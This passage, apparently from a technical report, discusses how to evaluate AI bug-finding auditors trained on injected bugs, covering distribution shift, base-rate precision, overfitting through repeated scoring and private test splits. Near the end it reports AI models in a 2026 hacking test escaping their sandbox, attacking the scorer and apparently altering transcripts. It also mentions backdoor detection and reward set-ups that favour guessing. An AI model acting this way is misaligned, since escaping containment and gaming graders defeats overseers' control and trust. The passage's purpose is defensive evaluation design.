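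Training rewards an auditor for knowing the injector's habits as much as for understanding the bugs. The 100 test bugs come from the same injector, so performance on them can't distinguish the two.

### What a model picks up from one injector

The injector's choice of bug matters as well as its style. Richter and Wehrheim (2021), in *DeepMutants*, describe a real Java bug in which a programmer used the variable `p1` instead of `p2`. A typical injector of the time replaced a variable with a random one, and would have chosen `p1` less than 15% of the time. Most of its other choices would have had the wrong type for that position. A detector trained on such swaps can do well on them by noticing mismatched types, which won't help it with the real bug. Richter and Wehrheim instead trained a language model alongside the detector to choose plausible replacements, and report that this produced better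 detectors on both artificial and real bugs.

Injectors built on language models can favor certain kinds of bugs because of their instructions. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told a coding agent to plant subtle bugs in 128 Python repositories. Most of the bugs involved faulty bookkeeping or data that one part of a program changed while another was still using it. The prompt had included several bugs of this kind as examples.

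A model also learns from its training data how often to expect a bug. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trains a model to judge short Python programs, using 11,076 prompts, half of them with a buggy program. The model earns 0.3 for calling any program correct, and a larger reward r for an input on which a buggy program behaves differently from the original. If r were 1 and a typical input, chosen without reading the program, exposed 70% of the bugs, guessing such an input every time would earn 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 on average, more than the 0.3 for always answering "correct". If only one program in 2,000 were buggy, the same habit would earn less than 0.0004.

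### A near-perfect detector on real bugs

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) measured how well training on injected bugs works on real code. The detectors were small by current standards, so the exact figures are out of date, but the experiment separates two causes of failure that most evaluations mix together.

"On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors" describes an experiment in which CuBERT, a language model for code, was trained to recognise Python functions that use the wrong variable. Half of the training functions had a randomly injected bug. On a test set made in the same way, the detector was close to perfect. When real bugs from GitHub replaced the injected ones in the test set, precision fell by 7 percentage points and recall by 56. Adding a large amount of clean code to imitate real repositories then reduced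 precision to 3%.

The detector lost recall because it had learned to recognize random swaps, and programmers don't choose the wrong variable at random. The real bugs were also wrong variables, so an unfamiliar category of mistake doesn't explain the loss. Precision collapsed for a different reason, which was the added clean code. Clean code can trigger false alarms, but it can't change how many bugs a detector finds.

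He et al. also tested BugLab, which learns which bugs to plant while it trains the detector, but it didn't solve either problem. With a second type of neural network, training on BugLab's bugs raised recall on real wrong-variable bugs from 36% to 51%. But the published figures imply that the share of clean functions flagged also rose, from about 15% to 24%. When the detector also had to identify the wrong variable, recall was about 16% with either injector, so the higher recall came mostly from flagging more functions.

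### Precision when bugs are rare

Take a detector with a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. On a balanced set, its precision is

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) = 94%.

He and colleagues cite an estimate that real code contains about one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones. Among 2,000 clean items and one buggy item, the detector raises 100 false alarms on average and finds 0.8 bugs, so its precision is

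0.80 / (0.80 + 2,000 × 0.05) = 0.8%.

A user would have to read about 126 reports to find one real bug. To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.04%.

The same arithmetic applies to a detector's stated confidence. Suppose a detector trained on balanced data gives a function a 99% chance of being buggy. Those are odds of 99 to 1, based on half of all functions containing a bug. If only one function is buggy for every 2,000 clean ones, the odds fall to 99 to 2,000, or a chance of about 5%. The detector would need a confidence of 99.95% on the balanced scale for its flag to be as likely right as wrong. A developer can raise the threshold without retraining, but a training set with one clean function per bug provides little data for learning to tell 99% from 99.95%.

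Prevalence also depends on what counts as an item. One bug among 2,001 functions is rare if the auditor judges each function separately, but the repository containing them is buggy. For an auditor of whole repositories, the number of false reports per repository is easier to interpret. A false-alarm rate of 5% per function would produce about 100 false reports in this repository.

### Adding real bugs in a second phase

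As a remedy, He and colleagues trained their model in two phases. For each type of bug, the first phase used about 150,000 clean functions and a copy of each with an injected bug. The second used a few hundred real bugs from GitHub and tens of thousands of clean functions from the same repositories. For wrong-variable bugs, the second phase used 626 bugs and 118,888 clean functions. The test bugs came from other repositories.

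The table compares this with other ways of using the data, for wrong variables and for wrong operators, such as `<` instead of `<=`.

| Training data | Wrong variable: precision | Wrong variable: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs, half buggy | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Real bugs, mostly clean code | no flags | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
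| Both of these mixed together | 5.7% | 24.1% | 13.0% | 41.6% |
| Injected bugs, then injected bugs in mostly clean code | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Injected bugs, then real bugs in mostly clean code | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

The wrong-variable test had 336 bugs and 61,539 clean functions. The rates imply that the detector trained only on balanced injected bugs found 119 of the bugs and raised about 3,350 false alarms, or 5.4% of the clean functions. A second phase with more injected bugs in mostly clean code cut the false alarms to 38, but the detector then found only 21 bugs. With real bugs in the second phase, it found 46 and raised 25 false alarms. Training on mostly clean code removed nearly all the false alarms, and the few hundred real bugs recovered some of the lost recall.

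For wrong operators, the remedy reduced the number of bugs found much less. The detector still found 216 of 491 bugs, down from 241, while its false alarms fell from about 2,250 to 197. Averaged over all thresholds, precision was three to four times higher with two-phase training than with injected bugs alone, so raising the original detector's threshold would not have achieved the same result.

Even in this test, bugs were more common than the estimate of one in 2,000, with one wrong-variable bug for every 183 clean functions. At one in 2,000, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 14% instead of 65%. He and colleagues also scanned 1,118 other repositories and examined 100 of the 427 wrong-variable warnings by hand. They judged 50 to be bugs and another 10 to be lesser problems, such as unused variables. The share of bugs was far above 14%, which suggests either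 that such bugs are more common than one in 2,000 or that some functions labeled clean in the test contained bugs.

Training on real bugs also taught the detector to flag violations of coding convention, because developers' fixes in the training data included them. Of 100 wrong-operator warnings from the scan, only 6 were bugs and 80 concerned convention, such as comparing a value to `None` with `==`. After filtering out such warnings, the team examined another 100 and found 37 bugs and 52 false alarms. For swapped function arguments, a third type of bug, 17 of 100 warnings were bugs and 80 were false alarms.

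### How CriticGPT did on natural bugs

OpenAI trained CriticGPT mostly on bugs that contractors had inserted to get past earlier critics. McAleese and colleagues tested it on held-out bugs of the same kind and on natural bugs. The natural bugs were mistakes in ChatGPT's code that a human rater had already noticed and described. They were less severe and easier for people to find, so CriticGPT's raw scores on the two sets aren't comparable. Its gain over ordinary ChatGPT on each set is more informative.

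That gain was larger on inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues report that the critic learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, critics trained by reinforcement learning alone could be less thorough than ChatGPT. The paper's explanation is that these critics had become more cautious, making fewer but more accurate claims, and had received less training than ChatGPT. A search procedure that generated 28 critiques and favoured longer ones recovered much of the thoroughness. With this procedure, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to ChatGPT's in 62.7% of comparisons on natural bugs.

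Training on inserted bugs looks better in a fairer comparison. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of ChatGPT on ordinary ChatGPT data, with a set-up and amount of training similar to CriticGPT's. Even without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this version on natural bugs. The researchers also trained critics on ratings of unmodified code only. These critics did much worse on both natural and inserted bugs, although GPT-4 did the grading instead of people.

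The suspected reason for the second result is that inserted bugs gave a more reliable training signal. Contractors who compare two critiques of the same code often disagree, but they agree more when they know of a specific bug that a good critique should mention. A critic could benefit from this even if the inserted bugs were unlike natural ones.

People need a critic more for bugs they have missed than for natural bugs that a rater has already noticed. Two other experiments come closer to testing this. In the first, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, a contractor re-examined the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.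 The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. About three-quarters of the flags led to no substantial change in the rating.

In the second experiment, contractors had to tell a correct program from an incorrect one on hard competition problems. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic gave them no significant help. McAleese and colleagues suspect the comparison was uneven because they had sampled many programs to get a correct one, while each critique was a single attempt.

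### Trained on real bugs, tested on injected ones

The mismatch also works in the other direction. In *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained three code models to recognise buggy Java methods. Some versions learned from real bugs in three public collections. Others learned from bugs injected by either LEAM, which imitates past bug fixes, or μBERT, which hides parts of the code and has a language model fill them in. They tested every version only on injected bugs, and never on bugs from the injector it had trained on.

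The models trained on another injector's bugs classified 69–78% of methods correctly, while those trained on real bugs classified 49–58% correctly. Guessing would get 50%. A detector trained on real bugs could therefore look worthless on a leaderboard of injected ones, even if it is useful to programmers.

This doesn't show that training on real bugs is worse. The experiment didn't test the models on real bugs, so those trained on them might have done well there or been weak everywhere. The injected bugs for training and testing also came from the same 15 projects, while the real bugs came from others. Ibrahimzada and colleagues name both this and the differences between real and injected bugs as likely causes of the result.

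The results also depended on which unseen injector supplied the test bugs. A CodeBERT model trained on LEAM's bugs found 58% of μBERT's bugs but only 41% of those from BUGFARM, the team's own injector. BUGFARM measures which statements a model gives the least weight to and changes only those.

### Agents trained on injected bugs since 2025

Most of the recent evidence of transfer to natural bugs concerns agents that repair code. The SWE-smith model described earlier learned from injected bugs and gained 33.4 points on real ones. Wu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on bugs that an agent had planted in 200 machine-learning repositories. Its score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in ordinary software, rose from 24% to 33%. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, also rose, from 69% to 71%, so some of what the model learned may be general coding skill.

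Sonwane and colleagues compared sources of training bugs more directly. They took a 32-billion-parameter model already trained on 5,621 successful repairs and trained each version of it on about 1,200 more from a single source. In one source, the agent planted bugs on purpose, and in another, the same agent introduced them by accident while building new features. The table shows the share of 500 real bugs that each version repaired, averaged over three runs.

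| Source of the added repairs | Real bugs repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 49.87% |
| Bugs an agent planted on purpose | 49.87% |
| SWE-smith | 50.53% |
| Reversed changes by human developers | 50.73% |
| Bugs an agent caused by accident | 51.93% |

Training on the deliberate bugs did not improve the score, while training on the accidental ones raised it by about two points, or ten more bugs fixed. The paper argues that accidental bugs are closer to those in real projects, and their mix of types looks more natural. But they were harder to fix, and the edits that introduced them touched 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for the real bugs in the test. The gain also did not carry over to a 14-billion-parameter model, where the same kind of added training lowered the score from 41.13% to 40.40%, although reinforcement learning on accidental bugs raised it to 42.20%.

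Repair scores don't show how well an agent would audit code. Every repair task contains a bug and comes with a description of it, so the agent never has to decide whether the code has a bug and can't raise a false alarm.

*World Models in Words* (2026) measured detection more closely, though for reasoning about physical scenes instead of code. It trained a model that reads images and text to prefer sound reasoning to reasoning with an injected error. The model chose correctly in 79% of pairs when the injected errors were of kinds it hadn't trained on, and in 71% when the errors were ones the original model had made itself. Guessing would be correct in 50% of pairs.

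One response is to make the injected errors more realistic. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) uses real bug fixes to train its injector to turn the fixed file back into the buggy one. This should bring the types and locations of its bugs closer to those of natural bugs, at least the ones that developers noticed and fixed.

Even realistic errors may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on injected errors did not teach models to correct their own mistakes. To check whether the injector had missed the relevant errors, the researchers took 100 solutions in which a trained model had made a calculation error in multiplication, and drew 10,000 samples from the injector at the point of each error. The samples included nearly all of the model's actual mistakes. Correcting one's own multiplication is a different task from auditing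 someone else's code, but the result suggests that a good match between error types does not guarantee transfer.

### Which results to ask for

A developer who has trained a critic on injected bugs should report its recall on bugs from the injector used in training, bugs from an injector not used in training, and natural bugs. The developer should compare each figure with the model's recall on the same kind of bug before that training. The numbers below are invented.

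| | Same injector | Unseen injector | Natural bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall before training | 45% | 43% | 30% |
| Recall after training | 75% | 55% | 36% |
| Gain in points | 30 | 12 | 6 |

If all three sets were equally hard to improve on, 18 of the 30 points would be specific to the injector, and a user would see only 6. More false alarms could outweigh even those 6 points. If training also raised the false-alarm rate on ordinary code from 2% to 4%, and there were one natural bug per 100 clean files, precision would fall from 13% to about 8%.

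The developer can measure recall and the false-alarm rate separately and calculate precision for any prevalence, so the test set doesn't need thousands of clean items for every bug. But measuring a low false-alarm rate still takes many clean items. An auditor that raises no false alarms on 100 clean twins could have a true false-alarm rate of 3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. With a recall of 0.80 and one bug per 2,000 clean items, that rate would mean a precision of about 1.3%. To show that the rate is below 0.04%, the developer would need about 7,500 clean items with no false alarms.

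These items should be ordinary files from the kind of code that users will audit, since clean twins cover only files suitable for injection. As with clean twins, someone has to check the flagged files for unrecorded real bugs before counting them as false alarms. A useful auditor must have a low false-alarm rate, so there won't be many to check.

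## Overfitting through repeated scoring

Developers can fit an auditor to a dataset without training it on any of the bugs. They try different prompts, tools or thresholds for flagging a file, score each version on the same bugs, and keep the one that did best. The winning score is part skill and part luck with those particular bugs. Adaptive overfitting is the rise in score that comes from choosing this way. It can happen even if no artifacts give the bugs away and the dataset has never leaked.

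### The best of 50 versions

Suppose an auditor has a true recall of 0.50, meaning that it would find half of all the bugs the injector could plant. On a random 100 of them, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, so a result of 0.45 or 0.55 would be unremarkable. Now the developers write 50 versions of the prompt, none of them really better than the others. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the 50 will lie about 2.25 standard errors above the average, so the expected best score is

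0.50 + 2.25 × 0.05 = 0.61.

The developers would report an 11-point gain from better prompting, but the chosen auditor would still find only half of the bugs in new code. Most of the inflation comes early, since the best of 10 versions would score about 0.58 and the best of 1,000 about 0.66.

Usually some versions are better than others. If the versions' true recalls also have a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected best score is about 0.66 and the winner's true recall averages 0.58, so half of the 16-point gain is real. Choosing the version with the best score was sensible, but that score overstates its true recall on average.

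Automated search makes it easy to produce many versions. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) studied two programs that repeatedly rewrite an agent's scaffold (the instructions and code around its model). Each run made 80 proposals. The study used 300 items to search for and select scaffolds, and a separate test set only to score the selected ones.

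*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the bias directly by comparing the scores of tuned winners with simulated reference values. The winners' scores were consistently inflated across 11 open-weight models. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated that one leaderboard score was 0.9 points too high and adjusted it to 78.3%. That is far less than 11 points, but the 11-point figure assumes only 100 items and 50 unrelated versions.

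A language model's score on the same items can also vary from run to run. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran an identical set-up twice on 15 tasks and got 0.733, then 0.867, a difference of two tasks. Running the winner several more times would average out this variation, but it would not remove the advantage of a prompt that happens to suit these 100 bugs.

### Versions that miss the same bugs

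Versions of one auditor usually share a model and most of a prompt, so they tend to find the same bugs. An easy sample of bugs raises all their scores, so picking the highest score inflates the result less than it would if the scores were independent. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the inflation from selection is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

If two versions each have a recall of 0.50 and agree on a share A of the bugs, ρ = 2A − 1. At 87.5% agreement, ρ is 0.75 and the inflation halves, from 11 points to just under 6. The luck they share remains, but it is as likely to lower the scores as to raise them, and the ordinary standard error already accounts for it.

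*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this similarity for 66 models that classify photographs from ImageNet, a widely used dataset. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. If we treat the models as equally accurate, that implies a correlation of about 0.6 between their mistakes, which would cut the inflation by more than a third.

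### Bugs that share a repository

The standard error of 0.05 assumes 100 unrelated bugs, but the running example has five in each of 20 repositories. An auditor that understands a repository's main library will probably find more of its bugs, and one that gets lost in the code will miss several together. The design effect measures how much this clustering increases the variance of the score. With m bugs per repository and a correlation of c between bugs in the same one, it is 1 + (m − 1)c. If c is 0.2,

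design effect = 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8.

The 100 bugs therefore carry as much information as about 56 independent ones (100/1.8), so the standard error rises from 0.05 to 0.067. If the 50 versions also do well on different repositories, the expected best score rises from 0.61 to 0.65.

Planting more bugs in the same repositories adds little information. With 50 bugs in each of the 20 repositories, the dataset would have 1,000 bugs but only about as much information as 93 independent bugs, and no number of extra bugs could raise that figure above 100. One bug in each of 100 unrelated repositories would match that limit. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and a team should estimate it from its own results.

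### When scores guide the next version

The calculations so far assume that all 50 versions existed before scoring began. Developers more often look at one result and write the next version in response, which can inflate scores much faster.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how much a score alone can reveal. On the 200 files in the running example, a program would submit 100 random lists of passes and flags without opening any file, and receive the share of each list that is correct. It would then discard the lists that scored below 50% and take a majority vote of the rest on each file. Each remaining list is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages, so the final list should score about 65% on these files, though it would score 50% on new ones.

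Few developers would do this deliberately, but many read the bugs their auditor missed and add an instruction for each, which uses far more information than a score provides. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested automatic tuning of the software around an agent, first on one group of tasks and then with new tasks added. One optimiser, GEPA, made strong gains on the first group but had weak or negative transfer to the new tasks.

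There is also a reason to expect less overfitting than the attack suggests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) had an AI agent develop a small language model, compressed the agent's strategy into prompts of 4 to 64 tokens, and gave these to other agents that had neither its code nor its validation data. A strategy that still works after such compression can't depend on many details of the validation set. "Check whether test data reach the training code" fits in a prompt that short, but 40 special cases copied from missed bugs don't. The same agents could still overfit when they had access to the validation data.

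### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets developers consult the same held-out items many times. The developers can study a training set freely, but they can question the holdout only through the algorithm. For an auditor, each set could contain 100 bugs. The team chooses a threshold T and a budget B, and the algorithm handles each new version as follows:

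1. It calculates the version's recall on both sets.
2. It compares the difference between them with T plus a small random amount.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the recall on the training set.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the recall on the holdout plus random noise, and reduces B by one.
5. Once B reaches zero, it stops answering.

With T at 0.10, if a version scores 0.56 on the training set and 0.52 on the holdout, the developers would normally receive 0.56 and learn only that the two scores roughly agree. If a version scores 0.70 and 0.52, they would receive an answer near 0.52 and use up one unit of the budget. The noise hides how much any single holdout bug contributed. This idea comes from differential privacy, which protects individuals in published statistics.

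Dwork and colleagues tested the method on random data with 10,000 items in each set and 10,000 variables, none of them related to the labels. They picked variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. With ordinary reuse of the holdout, the classifier's reported accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting.

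### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their algorithm for competition leaderboards, which only need to show each team's best result. The Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the best one shown so far by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Here is how it would treat five submissions with a margin of 0.05, rounding each new score to the nearest 0.05:

| Submission | Recall on the 100 bugs | Score shown |
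|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The developers can't tell whether their fourth version was slightly better than the third or much worse. With this margin, the displayed score can rise only about 20 times, however many versions they submit, so it gives them little information for tuning the next one. A second form of the algorithm calculates the margin as one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best so far. When Blum and Hardt ran 1,785 submissions to a real photo-rating competition through it, the ranking hardly changed.

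The Ladder limits steering, but if developers submit 50 unrelated versions, the displayed score will still climb towards that of the luckiest version. Blum and Hardt also prove that with k versions and n items, no method can bring the worst-case error below the order of √(log k / n), even if the developers chose every version before seeing any scores.

Small leaderboards are easier to exploit. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues simulated a leaderboard of about 40 items and 1,000 variables unrelated to the outcome. Their attack used jumps in the Ladder's displayed score to choose variables, adding them one at a time. After ten rounds, the leaderboard showed an error of about 0.4, although the expected error on new data was close to 1. The attack needs thousands of submissions. They propose displaying an average over random resamples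 of the leaderboard items instead of the exact score.

### What the guarantees mean at 100 bugs

A team can use the published theorems to calculate how many independent bugs it would need. The table assumes 50 versions, a maximum error of 10 points and 95% confidence.

| Method | Bugs needed |
|---|---|
| Exact scores, with all versions fixed in advance | about 380 |
| The Ladder, with versions chosen in response to scores | about 32,000 |
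| Thresholdout with a budget of one | about 1.3 million |

With 100 bugs, the Ladder's theorem guarantees only that the error is below about 0.7. Recall lies between 0 and 1, so this bound is almost uninformative. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

These are worst-case figures that hold against any strategy, so ordinary developers would need fewer bugs. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used a much lower threshold of 0.04. That threshold would be too low for 100 bugs, because the difference between an auditor's recalls on two sets of 100 has a standard error of about 0.07. Chance alone would push the difference past 0.04 more than half the time and quickly exhaust the budget. Raising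 the threshold to 0.15 would avoid most of these false alarms but would usually miss an 11-point inflation.

A simpler option for a team that has kept the result for every bug is to leave out one repository at a time, as in the classifier test for tells, and score the version that did best on the other 19 on the one left out. With 50 equally good versions, the average recall on the left-out repositories should be close to the true 0.50 instead of 0.61. The method fails if the developers wrote later versions after studying results from all 20 repositories, because no repository is then new to those versions. In that case, only bugs that played no part in development can give a clean estimate.

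### Why large test sets have held up

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether repeated scoring had made popular machine learning test sets useless. They built new test sets for two image datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, after researchers had been tuning models on the originals for almost ten years. Accuracy fell by 11–14 points on the new ImageNet images and by 3–15 points on the new CIFAR-10 ones.

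The better models lost less accuracy on the new images. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, and the order of the models barely changed. Adaptive overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, since they came from the longest series of choices. Recht and colleagues had followed the original procedures closely, but they concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

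Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided differences in difficulty by studying 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into a public part, used for scores during the competition, and a private part, used to decide the winner. Competitions had up to 35,000 submissions, yet the public and private scores mostly agreed. Top submissions showed more signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically under one percentage point. A later review, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), shows competitions with much larger gaps, but it selected them for those gaps, so they can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are.

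This evidence is reassuring about large test sets but has little bearing on sets of 100 bugs. With 10,000 independent items, the standard error at 50% accuracy is half a point, and the best of 50 unrelated versions would score only about 1.1 points too high. The same calculation gives 11 points of inflation for a set of 100 bugs.

The exceptions in the Kaggle data also resemble planted-bug datasets. One competition had a public test set of 90 items. Another had about 4,000 items, but all were brain recordings from seven people, much as 100 bugs may come from only 20 repositories. Roelofs and colleagues treat these as outliers and don't claim that adaptive overfitting caused their gaps, because small samples also make scores noisy. They suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

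Kaggle participants also normally see only one number per submission, while someone developing an auditor on an open dataset can read every missed bug. On the other hand, versions of one auditor may be even more alike than competing image classifiers, which would reduce the inflation. Blum and Hardt add that developers who check only whether a version clearly beats the previous best are in effect already following the Ladder. None of these studies used planted bugs, so the size of the effect on planted-bug datasets remains uncertain.

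Small test sets can still get heavy use. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest, had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The organisers acknowledged that this risked overfitting, even though participants never saw the tasks.

### Publishing only the best result

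Developers can also use the leaderboard itself to choose a version, if it lets them test several privately and publish one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this practice on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They couldn't see those variants' scores, so the count shows that Meta had the opportunity to select among variants, but not how much it gained from this.

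To measure the possible gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the difference. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

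Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. Some of that 38-point gap may be real, and publishing a variant that users truly prefer is not overfitting. The paper's simulations with more variants also mix real differences with luck, and it reports their results inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The paper discloses that several members of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

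Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once. For a planted-bug dataset, publishing even just the number of versions tested would help readers interpret a score. A recall of 0.61 on 100 bugs is good evidence of improvement over 0.50 if the developers tested one version, but very weak evidence if they tested 50 and reported the best.

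## Private splits

A private split holds back part of the dataset for scoring only, so that developers can't tune an auditor on those bugs and nobody can copy them into training data. The private score adds less to the public one when the hidden bugs share repositories, an injector or bug types with the public bugs, because an auditor can carry over what it has learned about them.

### What to hold back

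Dividing the running example by bug is easiest, but it could expose the private bugs. If the team published three of the five bugs in each repository and kept the other two private, every public item would include clean versions of the files with private bugs, because the auditor sees each buggy file with the rest of its repository unaltered. Anyone who kept those clean files could later find the private bugs by comparing them with the buggy versions.

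Splitting by repository avoids this. The team publishes 10 repositories with their 50 bugs and keeps the other 10 and their clean twins private. The private score measures how well the auditor does on code its developers haven't studied, though the same injector planted the same types of bug in both sets.

| Split | Public part | Private part | What a much lower private score may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
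| By bug | Three bugs from each of the 20 repositories | The other two | The auditor suits those particular bugs |
| By repository | All bugs in 10 repositories | All bugs in the other 10 | It suits the public repositories |
| By injector | Bugs that a language model planted | Bugs that people planted | It relies on the model's habits |
| By bug type | Test data that leak into training | Code that saves the worst model instead of the best | It looks for the faults its developers expected |

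Splitting a dataset by error type, with some types kept private, tests how much reviewers gain from knowing what to look for. The AI reviewers had this advantage when Zubeldia and colleagues named the planted error types in the prompt. With a split by type, developers could write such a prompt only for the public types.

Splits are easier to interpret if they change one thing at a time. Suppose an auditor finds 60% of the public bugs, 52% of the bugs the same injector planted in private repositories, and 43% of the bugs a new injector planted in those repositories. The 8-point drop coincides with the change of code, and the further 9-point drop with the change of injector. The new injector's bugs may also be harder to find, so interpreting the second drop requires the comparison with an unadapted auditor described earlier.

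*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) collects recent bug-repair tasks. Its best agent solved 22.96% of 216 tasks from repositories used in the original SWE-bench and 18.89% of 1,103 tasks from other repositories. The paper treats this as support for the idea that agents have overfitted to the original repositories, especially since the other repositories were generally simpler. But the 95% interval for the 4-point gap runs from about −2 to 10 points, even if the tasks are independent, so the gap could be due to chance.

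### Comparing public and private scores

Suppose the team doubles its dataset to 200 bugs in 40 repositories and keeps half of the repositories private. After a year, an auditor finds 78 of the 100 public bugs and 61 of the 100 private ones. The gap is 17 points, and its standard error is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 100 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 100) = 0.064.

The 95% interval is therefore roughly 4 to 30 points. But bugs in the same repository aren't independent, and with the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, the interval widens to about 0 to 34 points. To measure the gap to within 5 points either side, the team would need about 630 independent bugs in each part.

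A gap this large probably isn't due to chance alone, but it doesn't prove overfitting. The private bugs may be harder, which can easily happen if the team made them later, with a better injector or after filtering out the bugs that some model could find. The private repositories may be larger or messier, and the private run may have had a stricter time limit or no access to library manuals. If the auditor also raised fewer false alarms on the private clean twins, it may just have flagged fewer files in the private split.

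Random assignment prevents a systematic difference in difficulty between the published and private bugs. The team makes all 200 bugs, finishes every check and filter, and then randomly chooses which repositories to publish. Chance differences remain, but the interval that allows for clustering accounts for them. The team can also reduce them by pairing repositories of similar size and difficulty and publishing one from each pair, chosen at random. Recht and colleagues couldn't assign images randomly because they made their new test sets years after the originals.

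The team has to draw the private split before it releases the public bugs. If it makes a private set after developers have worked on the public bugs, the two sets may differ in ways whose effect on scores can't be separated from overfitting. The team can at least estimate the difference in difficulty by running an auditor that nobody has tuned on the public bugs on both sets, as it would after a change of injector.

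Random assignment works for a split by repository, but it can't make two injectors or two types of bug equally difficult.

### Who holds the items and who runs the auditor

If the team sends its private files to the developers and asks for reports back, the files are no longer private, and a person could find the bugs by hand. It is safer for whoever holds the files to run the auditor as well. TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, worked this way. It paid teams to detect backdoors planted in trained neural networks, rather than bugs in ordinary code. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off.

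*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested trojan detectors. NIST normally divided the models for each round into a public training set and two private sets, called test and holdout. The image-classification round of February 2021 had 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models. Teams uploaded their detectors in containers, and NIST ran them on virtual machines with no network connection. The teams got back scores and any relevant logs. A separate server ran each detector on a few public models so that teams could fix software errors without using the private ones.

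NIST accepted a submission from each team about every 12 hours. That allows about 60 a month, enough to overfit a small test set using only the scores. NIST also ran the best detectors on the holdout set. A detector that did much better on the test set than on the holdout set would probably have been overfitted.

The team in the running example could follow the same plan with tighter limits. It might accept one version of each auditor per quarter, return only the recall and the false-alarm rate, and publish the number of versions tested. It would read the transcripts but not return them, because they quote the private files. It would not return logs either, since a submitted program could copy private code into its own log. The developers would then get little help working out why their auditor failed.

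Isolation can also fail. Angulo and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, models in an OpenAI test of hacking skills escaped their sandbox and broke into another organisation's systems. OpenAI first said the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that they were targeting the scorer. The investigators also found altered transcripts. The team should therefore keep the answer key on a separate machine, score the reports only after the session ends, and keep network records where the auditor can't edit them.

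### What passes through a model provider's servers

Even if the holder runs the auditor's software, the language model behind it often runs elsewhere. Each request then sends some of the private code to the model provider.

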